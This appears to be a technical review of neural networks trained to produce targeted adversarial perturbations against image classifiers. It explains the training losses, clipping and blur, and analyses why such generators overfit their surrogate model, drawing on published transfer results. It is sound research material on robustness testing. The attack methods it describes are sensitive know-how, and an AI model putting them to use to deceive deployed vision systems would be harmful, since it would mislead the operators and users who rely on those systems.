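# Generative perturbation models for targeted attacks: how they are trained and why they overfit the surrogate model

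## What a targeted perturbation generator does

A targeted perturbation generator is a neural network that slightly changes the pixels of any photograph so that an image classifier assigns it to one wrong class the attacker chooses. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input so close to an ordinary one that a person would still label it correctly, while a model misclassifies it. The attacker trains the generator once, against a classifier whose weights are available, and then produces each altered image with a single run of the network. Researchers judge the generator mainly by its effect on classifiers that were not used in training.

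Attackers work within a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which caps the change to any single pixel value. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, then $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any value in the image. The budget is usually 16 on the 0–255 scale of image files, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The cap applies to each value separately, so an attack can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image at once.

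A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, so a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class out of 999. Its difficulty also depends on which class is chosen, while an untargeted attack can succeed with whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cat, which is easier to turn into a dog than into an aeroplane.

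### Access to the model

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has at most its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, divides black-box attacks by what the attacker uses. Some attacks search using the class scores the model returns, some use only the final label, and transfer attacks use nothing from the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a classifier with known weights, and then submits it to the victim model.

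Transfer matters for testing because operators of deployed systems usually keep their weights private, so a realistic test has to work without access to them. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) warn that inefficient targeted attacks can lead testers to overestimate a model's robustness. A victim model that withstands a poor attack may be robust, or it may just differ from the surrogate in ways the attack did not account for.

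The usual measure is the targeted transfer rate, the share of perturbed images that a victim model assigns to the target class. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calculates this rate only over images that already succeeded on the surrogate, while Naseer and colleagues calculate it over all perturbed images. The two figures are nearly equal when success on the surrogate is close to 100%.

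### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier ends in a list of raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with three classes (dog, cat and fire truck) might assign a photograph of a dog the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Cross-entropy, $-\ln p_t$, measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label $t$. It is 0.17 for "dog" and 3.17 for "fire truck".

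An untargeted attacker raises the cross-entropy of the true class, "dog", from 0.17, and succeeds if "cat" scores higher than "dog". A targeted attacker who wants "fire truck" lowers the cross-entropy of that class from 3.17. If a perturbation moves the logits to 2, 1 and 5, where 5 is the logit for "fire truck", the probability of "fire truck" rises to 0.94 and its cross-entropy falls to 0.07.

The gradient of the loss determines how the attack changes the logits. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to each logit is the class's probability, minus one for the target class. In the original photograph that gives 0.84 for dog, 0.11 for cat and −0.96 for fire truck, so a step against the gradient raises the fire-truck logit and lowers the other two, mostly dog. Backpropagation carries these three numbers back through the surrogate's layers to give every pixel a gradient. The logit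 gradients shrink as the attack succeeds, and when the fire-truck probability reaches 0.94, the fire-truck derivative is −0.06.

The attacker's only information about the target class, "fire truck", is one score computed with the surrogate model's weights. This calculation uses no pictures of fire trucks. A victim model with different weights computes different logits from the same pixels and may still rank "dog" highest.

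### Three ways to make a perturbation

An iterative attack optimises a separate perturbation $\delta$ for each image. At every step it computes the loss $\ell$ on the surrogate, moves each pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, and clips the result back into the budget:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big)$$

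Wang and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 and steps of 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Ten steps are just enough to change a pixel by the full budget in one direction, so the thirtyfold increase is a rough indication of how much harder the targeted problem is. The targeted attack needs no training, but each image requires 300 forward and backward passes through the surrogate. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) points out that the optimisation must start from scratch for each new image.

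A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the original algorithm in 2016. As *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) describes it, the algorithm runs through a set of images, adds up perturbations computed for each of them and rescales the sum. The attacker runs this optimisation once, or once per target class for a targeted attack. Applying the pattern then takes one addition per pixel and no network. Because the same pattern has to work on images as different as a beach and a face, it succeeds less often than perturbations adapted to each image. Poursaeed and colleagues tested both kinds on Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier they had trained against, with a perturbation budget of 10 and ten randomly drawn target classes. Universal patterns reached the target on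 52.0% of images, and adapted perturbations on 89.1%.

To build a targeted perturbation generator, the attacker optimises the weights of a network $G$ instead of optimising pixels directly. The attacker feeds $G$ many images, adds its output to each, runs the sum through the frozen surrogate and adjusts $G$ until the loss for the target class is low. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate, and one forward pass of $G$ produces a perturbation specific to the input image.

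Training takes most of the computation. Naseer and colleagues train on 50,000 images for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), which makes a million perturbed images for one target class, not counting the augmented copies that their method adds. An iterative attack that takes 300 steps per image reaches a million passes through the surrogate model after about 3,300 images. So a generator needs less computation than the iterative attack once there are more than a few thousand images per target, on a rough count that ignores running the generator itself. Naseer and colleagues attack 49,950 validation images for each target, which would take the iterative attack about 15 million passes.

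Once trained, a generator produces adversarial examples much faster than a full optimisation does. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image for their generator on a graphics card of the time. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that a batch of 1,000 adversarial examples took under 0.01 seconds with a generator, 0.06 seconds with a method that takes a single gradient step, and more than three hours with a full optimisation. These times exclude training the generator, so the comparison is fair only for someone with many images to attack.

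### The first generators

The idea goes back to *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017), which borrowed it from artistic style transfer, where a trained network had already replaced a slow gradient descent on each picture. Baluja and Fischer trained one network per target class against a frozen classifier. Their loss has two parts. The first, weighted by a factor $\beta$, penalises the squared difference between the altered image and the original. The second compares the classifier's output with a re-ranked version of its original output, in which the target class gets 1.5 times the highest probability and all the values are then rescaled to sum to one. In a three-class example with fire truck as the target, probabilities of 0.84 for dog, 0.11 for cat and 0.04 for fire truck would become 0.38, 0.05 and 0.57. Dog still ranks above cat, an order they kept in order to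 change the image as little as possible.

Training the generator requires no labels for the training images, only the classifier's outputs, and the method worked on more than small images of digits. Baluja and Fischer trained 20 networks against Inception-ResNet-v2, then a leading ImageNet classifier. Each took hours to train, whereas the classifier had taken weeks. The networks that redrew the whole image produced the target class on 57% to 92% of test images. For those that only added a perturbation, success varied widely by target, from almost none for "volcano" to as much as 86% for "zebra". These networks also tended to add nearly the same pattern to every image, in one case a faint soccer ball. A generator can adapt its perturbation to each image, but in practice it may learn something close to a universal perturbation.

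Baluja and Fischer also ran the first transfer test, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their generators reached the target on 82.5% of images with the classifier they had trained against, and on between 7.7% and 28.9% with four other classifiers. One of those four had the same architecture as the surrogate and differed only in its random starting weights, but it was no more vulnerable than the rest, at 15.7%. Training against three classifiers at once raised that figure to 34.7%.

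Adversarial Transformation Networks had no hard limit on the perturbation, since $\beta$ only balances visibility against success. Poursaeed and colleagues added one by scaling the generator's output to a fixed norm. Their framework also covered universal and image-dependent attacks, each either targeted or untargeted, as well as attacks on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel). With a fixed limit and a shared data set, later researchers could compare generators fairly with each other and with iterative attacks.

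AdvGAN, the method of Xiao and colleagues, added a second network to the training. This discriminator learns to tell perturbed images from real ones, and the generator has to satisfy it as well as mislead the classifier. (Naseer and colleagues use the same word, discriminator, for the surrogate model, which has nothing to do with judging realism.) The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

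where the first term is the loss for the target class, the second comes from the discriminator, and the third penalises perturbations above a chosen size. On MNIST the full loss reached 98.3% success, against 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's. In a test with 50 paid workers, who compared ImageNet-style photographs with their altered versions, the workers picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, which is about chance.

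Whether the discriminator helps in general is less clear. Poursaeed and colleagues tried a similar combination for universal perturbations and got worse results than with the classification loss alone. Both findings can be right because the settings differ so much. Their experiment used ImageNet and one fixed pattern for all images, while the other used MNIST and a separate pattern for each image.

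Xiao and colleagues call AdvGAN's setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the model's weights only while training the generator. For victims whose weights were unavailable, they trained a local copy to imitate the victim's outputs and attacked the copy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, attacks on two victim models succeeded 10.3% and 13.3% of the time when the copy had learned only from ordinary images. Success rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when they kept querying the victim with freshly perturbed images and updated the copy to match. The second procedure is no longer a pure transfer attack, but the comparison shows that a surrogate can imitate a victim on normal photographs and still respond quite differently to perturbed ones.

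Training on tens of thousands of images should keep a generator from overfitting to any single photograph, but it may not prevent overfitting to the surrogate, because every image passes through the same model. Yang and colleagues argue that a generator should overfit less than an iterative attack, which tunes some 150,000 pixel values to one image and one model, because the generator has to find changes that work across many images. *Dual-Flow* (2025) also credits methods that learn from a whole data set with stronger transfer. However, quirks in the surrogate's weights that are present for every image do not average out, and more images may only help the generator exploit them more reliably. Gu and colleagues list a weaker dependence on the surrogate's class boundaries among the general advantages of generators, but they cite Naseer and colleagues, who claim that advantage for their own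 method and say that earlier generators lacked it. The digit classifier that shared the surrogate's architecture but resisted the attack in 84% of cases suggests that a generator can learn from a great many images and still fit one particular set of weights.

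## How the generator is trained against a surrogate

Training repeats a short loop, in which the surrogate supplies every correction to the generator's weights:

1. Draw a batch of images $x$ from the training set.
2. Run them through the generator $G$, which outputs an altered version of each.
3. Smooth the output with a fixed blur (some methods skip this).
4. Clip every pixel value to the perturbation budget, which gives $x'$.
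5. Run $x'$ through the frozen surrogate and compute the loss for the target class.
6. Backpropagate the loss through the surrogate, the clipping and the blur into $G$, and update the weights of $G$ only.

The gradients in step 6 pass through the surrogate's layers, but the optimiser updates only the generator's weights. If it also updated the surrogate, the quickest way to lower the loss would be to make the surrogate output "fire truck" for every image, and the generator would learn nothing useful.

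### The generator network

Poursaeed and colleagues tried two existing networks for turning one image into another, U-Net and the ResNet generator, and the ResNet generator did better in most of their experiments. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019), which introduced the Cross-Domain Attack (CDA), also uses a ResNet generator. Naseer and colleagues kept the same architecture in 2021, so the architecture cannot explain why their 2021 results differ from those of the earlier generators.

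The network shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it again. For a 224 by 224 photograph, a typical version first computes 64 feature maps at full size. Two downsampling layers each halve the width and height and double the number of maps, which leaves 256 maps of 56 by 56. Six residual blocks then process these maps. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so the content of the photograph is preserved even if the corrections are small. Two upsampling layers restore the original size, and a final layer outputs three colour values per pixel within the valid range. The network has about 7.8 million weights, 90% of them in the residual blocks.

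Downsampling saves computation and widens the area that each output pixel depends on. Counting through the layers gives a square about 120 pixels across, roughly half the width of the photograph. The generator can therefore adapt its pattern to whole objects, not only to the nearest few pixels. Poursaeed and colleagues saw features of both the target class and the input image in their perturbations.

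### Smoothing and clipping

In CDA and in the 2021 method, the generator outputs a complete image, and nothing inside the network keeps that image close to the original. Naseer and colleagues enforce the budget with

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(W * G(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

Here $W * G(x)$ is the generator's output after the blur. The inner maximum and minimum keep each value within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the outer clip keeps it between 0 and 255. For example, suppose $\epsilon = 16$ and a pixel has an original value of 120 and a value of 200 after the blur. The maximum of 200 and 104 is 200, and the minimum of 136 and 200 is 136, so the pixel ends up at 136. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

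Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), the method of Poursaeed and colleagues, uses no blur and enforces the budget by scaling instead of clipping. Its generator outputs only the perturbation, which the method multiplies by $\min(1, \epsilon / \|G(x)\|_\infty)$ before adding it to the image. A single extreme value therefore weakens the whole pattern. If $\epsilon$ is 16 and the largest change in the raw perturbation is 80, every change shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a change of 10 elsewhere in the image becomes 2. Clipping would have left that change at 10.

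The clipping has to happen during training and let gradients through. If the attacker clipped only after training, the generator would have learned to mislead the surrogate with changes far above the budget, and clipping them could remove whatever had worked. An operation such as rounding to whole numbers would also fail, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and no correction would reach the generator.

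The minimum and maximum pass the gradient unchanged where the smoothed output is within the budget, which for the example pixel means between 104 and 136, and pass no gradient outside that range. The example pixel's smoothed output is 200, and a slightly different output would still end up at 136, so this pixel contributes no gradient. The generator keeps learning because it uses the same weights at every position and for every image, and other pixels fall within their limits.

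The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. Naseer and colleagues use a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel, and the CDA experiments set its width, $\sigma$, to 1. This gives the centre a weight of 0.20, each side neighbour 0.12 and each corner 0.08. Flat areas stay the same, and a ripple that repeats every eight pixels keeps 84% of its height. A one-pixel checkerboard of +16 and −16 shrinks to ±0.15 because the positive and negative terms almost cancel. The kernel's weights are fixed, so training cannot remove the blur. The generator also cannot compensate by producing a stronger checkerboard, because the blur reduces even one of pure black and white to about ±1.

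Naseer and colleagues say that the blur steers the generator away from redundant high frequencies and towards a more meaningful solution. However, clipping can bring sharp edges back into the finished perturbation, because the limits $x \pm \epsilon$ follow the fine detail of the photograph.

The effect of smoothing on transfer depends on the victim model. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports untargeted success rates for a generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3. Smoothing lowered the rate on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6%, but raised the rates on three classifiers whose training data included adversarial examples from 65–75% to 76–85%. Kernels larger than 3 by 3 weakened the attack.

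### The GAP loss and its gradient

Later papers usually describe GAP's loss as cross-entropy, but the targeted loss that Poursaeed and colleagues published is the logarithm of the cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{GAP}} = \ln H, \qquad H = -\ln p_t$$

The logarithm makes a surprising difference to the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient from the fire-truck example follows from writing the loss in terms of the logits $z$:

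$$H = -\ln \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -z_t + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term is −1 for the target logit and 0 for all the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 for the target class and 0 otherwise, the two terms add up to

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

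*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) derives the gradient by first differentiating the softmax, treating the labelled class separately from the rest. A step against the gradient pushes the target logit up with strength $1 - p_t$. This strength falls from 0.90 when the target probability is 0.10 to 0.001 when it is 0.999, an effect called saturation.

By the chain rule, GAP's logarithm divides this gradient by $H$. Near the end of training, $H$ is almost equal to $1 - p_t$, so after the division the push approaches 1. The last column of the table shows the logit loss, $-z_t$, which Zhao and colleagues proposed for iterative attacks and whose push is always 1.

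| Target probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from GAP's logarithm | Push from the logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1 |

On paper, then, the first generator with a hard budget did not have the fading gradient that later authors associate with cross-entropy.

### The relativistic loss of CDA

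CDA's main idea is to compare the surrogate's scores on the perturbed image with its scores on the clean one. If $a'$ and $a$ are the logits for the two images and $y$ is the true class, its relativistic cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{RCE} = -\ln \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

An untargeted attacker trains the generator to maximise this loss. The gradient is still $r_i - y_i$, but $r$ is now the softmax of the differences between the adversarial and clean logits. For the photograph of a dog with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and fire truck, ordinary cross-entropy gives the dog logit a derivative of 0.84 − 1 = −0.16 before the generator has changed anything. The differences are all zero at that point, so each $r_i$ is one third and the relativistic derivative is −0.67, about four times as large. With 1,000 classes and a surrogate that is 99.9% sure of the true class, the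 derivatives would be −0.001 for ordinary cross-entropy and −0.999 for the relativistic loss, which therefore avoids the saturation that an untargeted attack on a confident surrogate otherwise starts with.

The relativistic loss also seems to help in practice. With a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, it raised untargeted success on four other ImageNet classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points, for instance from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the authors had not explained the fundamental reason for the benefit. The published paper points to the larger gradients and also suggests that the generator learns a contrast between clean and perturbed images that depends less on the kind of picture.

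Neither explanation carries over to targeted attacks, for which the same paper gives a different loss:

$$\min_G\ \mathrm{CE}(a', t) + \mathrm{CE}(a, y)$$

The second term depends only on the clean image and the frozen surrogate, so its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is zero. This leaves ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed image, which saturates in the way that GAP's logarithm avoids.

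Naseer and colleagues nevertheless describe CDA as relativistic when they use it as a baseline for targeted attacks. They may have put the target class into the relativistic formula, but that would not stop the fading either. In the fire-truck example, where the logits end at 2, 1 and 5, ordinary cross-entropy still gives a push of 0.06. The relativistic version gives the target a probability of 0.99 and a push of only 0.01, because it counts the target's full rise from a low starting point.

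In tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CDA beat GAP by 2 to 7 percentage points on four victim models. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the two were within 1 point of each other. The published methods differ in both their loss and how they enforce the perturbation budget, so it is hard to tell whether the loss caused the gain.

### Whether saturation limits transfer

The best evidence that saturation matters comes from iterative attacks. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 with 50 images and tracked the logit margin, the gap between the target's logit and those of other classes. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose sharply in the first few steps and then stopped growing, after which all the logits fell together. Under the logit loss, the margin kept rising, and many more of the images transferred to VGG-16. A larger margin on the surrogate plausibly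 helps because the victim's boundary may lie further out than the surrogate's.

Weng and colleagues also made cross-entropy behave like the logit loss by dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A margin that would have stalled at $v$ then stalls at $T \times v$. With $T = 20$, the curves looked much like those of the logit loss. Another version divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, which keeps the target probability below 0.73 however large the margin gets. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that a further rescaling of this kind beats the logit loss, so a constant gradient is apparently not the best choice.

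It is less clear that the shrinking size of the gradient causes the stall, because an iterative attack steps by the sign of the gradient, which doesn't depend on its size. The usual momentum version, as Wang and colleagues define it, also divides each gradient by its total size. The gradient's direction probably matters too. Cross-entropy pushes against each rival class in proportion to its probability, so most of the push is against the surrogate's strongest rivals, which may differ from the victim model's. A higher temperature spreads the push over more classes.

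For generators the effect is harder to predict. Most researchers train them with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If all gradients shrank a hundredfold, the steps would soon be nearly as large as before. But Adam does not correct for differences in gradient size between images. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the target logit is 900 times as large for an image with a target probability of 0.10 as for one at 0.999. The updates therefore depend mainly on the images on which the generator still fails, and they do little to move the others further past the surrogate's decision boundary.

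GAP's logarithm corrects this imbalance only if it acts on each image's loss separately. If it acts on the average loss of a batch, it multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same number, and Adam cancels most of that scaling. This might be why GAP does no better than CDA, even though its loss looks stronger in theory.

### A typical training run

Naseer and colleagues draw their 50,000 images at random from the ImageNet training set. They train the generator for 20 epochs in batches of 20 images, which gives 50,000 updates, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. CDA uses the same learning rate but often trains on other images, such as 80,000 paintings or 50,000 comics, for ten epochs.

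Longer training can make the attack less effective against some victims. In the CDA experiments, untargeted success on an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 rose with each epoch, while success on an adversarially trained version fell. The perturbations were smoother in the first epochs and had strong local patterns later. The authors stopped training early for attacks on adversarially trained models, which assumes that the attacker knows what kind of model the victim is.

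Each training run produces a generator for one target class and one surrogate or fixed group of surrogates. Naseer and colleagues released generators for ten target classes for each of three groups of surrogates, and for 100 classes with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a single surrogate would take 1,000 runs and a billion perturbed images.

### What a frozen surrogate can teach

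With a class-boundary signal, the loss depends on the perturbed image only through the surrogate's logits. Suppose two perturbations produce identical logits, one by adding something like wheels and ladders and the other by adding a texture that only this surrogate associates with fire trucks. Both get the same loss, so training does not favour the first, even if only the first would transfer to other models.

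A formula in *S4ST* (2024), a paper on iterative targeted attacks, shows how little information about the target class the signal contains. A classifier's last layer computes each logit as $w_i^\top \phi + b_i$, where $\phi$ is the list of features from the layer before and $w_i$ is a list of weights for class $i$. The gradient that reaches the features is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \phi} = (p_t - 1)\,w_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,w_i$$

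The generator thus gets all its information about fire trucks from $w_t$ and the features that the surrogate's earlier layers respond to. The weights in $w_t$ only have to separate fire trucks from 999 other classes in ordinary photographs, so they can omit most of what makes a fire truck recognisable and include patterns that the surrogate picked up by chance in training.

Still, some of what a generator learns from one frozen network applies to others. In one CDA experiment, the surrogate was ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. A generator trained against it on comics changed the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers on 50% to 68% of photographs, at a budget of 16. Random noise of the same size changed 23% to 34%, so its perturbations exploit something that networks with quite different tasks share. But the attack was untargeted. A targeted loss based on class scores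 needs a surrogate that has a logit for the target class, and ChexNet has none for a class such as "fire truck".

The surrogate's inner layers provide more information than its scores. *NAT* (2025) describes how several generators after GAP learned to push the features of the perturbed image, at one chosen layer, away from those of the original. This moves the features away from "dog" but not specifically towards "fire truck". A targeted attack also needs target features to move towards, which some later methods take from real images of the target class. Others change the surrogate itself during training, so that a pattern that exploits one particular set of weights stops working.

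## How overfitting shows and why class boundaries cause it

Surrogate overfitting appears as a gap between the white-box rate, which is the share of perturbed images that the surrogate classifies as the target class, and the black-box rate, which is the targeted transfer rate. If the surrogate classifies 98 of 100 perturbed photographs as "fire truck" and a victim model classifies only 6 that way, the gap is 92 percentage points, and most of what the generator learned does not work against that victim.

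A low black-box rate alone does not prove that the generator overfitted to the surrogate, because it might have overfitted to its source images, the photographs it trained on. In that case, it would also fail on new photographs when attacking the surrogate. Feng, Xu and colleagues distinguish the two problems in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*. Published results nearly rule out the source images as the cause. Naseer and colleagues tested GAP on ImageNet validation photographs, which were not in its training set, and it reached the target on more than 96% of them with each of three surrogates.

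The perturbation might also be too weak, and in the simplest case it fails on the surrogate too. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved each image in a straight line along the surrogate's gradient. Most images never reached the target class on the surrogate, however far they were moved.

A perturbation can also be strong enough for the surrogate but too weak for a victim that resists small changes. Testing a larger budget helps distinguish this from overfitting. Naseer and colleagues trained GAP against an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested it on versions of ResNet-50 that had been trained differently. On a version trained with adversarial examples, doubling the budget from 16 to 32 raised the targeted transfer rate from 1.9% to 26.3%, so much of the failure at 16 was due to weakness. On a version trained with AugMix, which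 mixes distorted copies of each training image, the rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.9%, which suggests that the pattern itself suited the surrogate and not the victim.

### The gap in published results

The most widely used figures come from the 2021 paper by Naseer and colleagues, who compared GAP with MIM, an iterative attack that accumulates gradients across steps as momentum. The table gives the percentage of images classified as the target class, averaged over ten target classes with 49,950 images each, at a perturbation budget of 16.

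| Surrogate | Attack | On the surrogate | On VGG-19 | On DenseNet-121 | On ResNet-50 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | MIM | 99.91 | – | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| VGG-19 | GAP | 98.23 | – | 16.19 | 15.83 | 5.89 |
| DenseNet-121 | MIM | 99.90 | 1.85 | – | 2.71 | 1.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | GAP | 97.30 | 39.01 | – | 47.85 | 39.25 |
| ResNet-50 | MIM | 98.76 | 1.58 | 3.37 | – | 3.39 |
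| ResNet-50 | GAP | 96.81 | 58.47 | 71.72 | – | 64.89 |

GAP's success rate falls by 92 points from the surrogate VGG-19 to the victim ResNet-152, but by only 38 from the surrogate ResNet-50 to the victim VGG-19. MIM's falls by 97 points on the second pair. MIM has a higher success rate than GAP on every surrogate but a lower one on every victim, so the white-box rate does not predict transfer here.

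These figures are out of date as a ranking of attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a 400-step iterative attack that combined momentum with random resizing, shifting and rescaling of the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 93.2% of images, compared with 79.6% for the generators that Naseer and colleagues had released. The older figures are still useful because GAP and MIM do little to counter overfitting, so its effects are easy to see.

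### How transfer depends on the pair of models

Transfer tends to fall as the surrogate and victim models become less alike. Naseer and colleagues tested this within families of networks that share a design but differ in size, mainly with their own generator, TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations), which trains on images of the target class. Transfer fell as the difference in size grew, whether the victim was larger or smaller than the surrogate. For example, perturbations trained against ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker model. Large models being harder to attack would therefore not explain the drop in both directions.

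GAP's results follow a similar pattern across families. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, and VGG-19 has none. When GAP was trained against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 assigned the target class to 72% of images and VGG-19 to 58%. When it was trained against DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 48% of images and VGG-19 to 39%.

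Similarity between the surrogate and the victim cannot fully explain transfer, because swapping the two models changes the transfer rate but not their similarity. GAP reached the target on 58% of images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim, but on only 16% with the roles reversed. Something about VGG-19 makes it a poor surrogate for any victim.

Models also differ in ways other than architecture. The AugMix version of ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the surrogate, yet GAP did worse on it (52%) than on DenseNet-121 (72%). Similarly, in Baluja and Fischer's earlier work on digit classifiers, the one that shared the surrogate's architecture was no more vulnerable than the others. Knowing the victim's architecture may therefore help an attacker less than expected.

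### Leaving the true class without reaching the target

A targeted attack can mislead a victim model and still fail, if the victim picks a wrong class other than the target. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* measures both outcomes for TTP and for the paper's own generator, M3D, which trains against two changing surrogates. The two generators were about equally good at changing the victims' predictions away from the original class, but M3D reached the target more often. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP reached it on 78% to 82% of images across four victims, and M3D on 92% to 94%.

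So the weaker generator had moved most of the extra images out of their original class, but not into the target class. An untargeted error rate would not have shown this difference.

The split was much wider in the iterative attacks of Liu and colleagues. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five classifiers all labelled correctly, and chose for each a target class far from the true one in meaning. Untargeted examples made on ResNet-50 misled the other four models 77% to 82% of the time. Targeted examples made on the same model always reached the target there, but on the other models they did so only 1% to 4% of the time. Raising the average change per pixel value from about 23 to about 31 left the targeted rates between 0% and 5% across all pairs of models, so the perturbations were not simply too weak. (These are root-mean-square changes, and both are larger than a budget of 16 would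 allow.)

They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier with its own set of labels. Of 100 examples made on VGG-16, 57 got labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2 got labels close to the target. The authors judged the labels by eye, so the counts are imprecise, but the difference is large. Both counts use the same images, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between separate targeted and untargeted attacks.

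Zhao and colleagues also found overfitting in the perturbation itself, which one network may classify as the target while another does not. They rescaled the perturbations and gave them to classifiers without the photographs. VGG-19 assigned 75% of the patterns that TTP had learned from it to the target class, while DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 did so for only 9% and 11%. For the patterns that TTP learned from ResNet-50, the rate was lower on the surrogate itself, at 41%, but reached 34% on DenseNet-121 and 25% on VGG-19.

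### Boundaries and gradients

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that decision boundaries alone determine whether an adversarial example transfers. An untargeted example succeeds on the victim exactly when one of the victim's boundaries separates the original image from the altered one. By the same reasoning, a targeted example succeeds only if it lies inside the victim's region for the target class. This is true of any classifier, almost by definition, so it doesn't explain why an attack ends up inside the surrogate's region for that class but outside the victim's.

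Liu and colleagues examined the shape of those regions by moving a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one at random. They recorded the label that each of the five classifiers gave at every point on the resulting plane. The boundaries around the true class lined up well, so a step that took the image out of "anemone fish" on one model usually did so on the others. Further out, the labels differed between models, even among the three ResNets.

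The target class was usually not on the plane, where each of the five classifiers gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. A targeted attack therefore has to find a direction that leads to the target class's region, and it gets that direction from the surrogate.

When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 misled two models, both gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, far more often than expected by chance with 999 wrong classes. Some wrong classes are evidently close to the image for many models, which mostly helps untargeted attacks.

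In another plot, Liu and colleagues used the direction of a targeted example that they had optimised on four of the models together. The target regions of those four models lined up. The target region of ResNet-101, which they had left out of the optimisation, had almost the same centre but was much smaller. This is probably the best picture of surrogate overfitting in the literature, because it shows how an image can be well inside the surrogates' target regions and just outside the victim's. But the plot covers only one photograph, and the four surrogates agree partly because the attack optimised the direction for all of them.

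In the same plots, VGG-16 had a small hole in the middle of its "anemone fish" region, and the other models had no such hole. An attack that stopped there would succeed on VGG-16 but fail on the others.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' gradients for the same images. For every pair of models, the gradients were nearly at right angles (cosine close to zero). A small step along the surrogate's gradient therefore has almost no effect by itself on the victim. Naseer and colleagues cite this as a reason targeted attacks transfer poorly.

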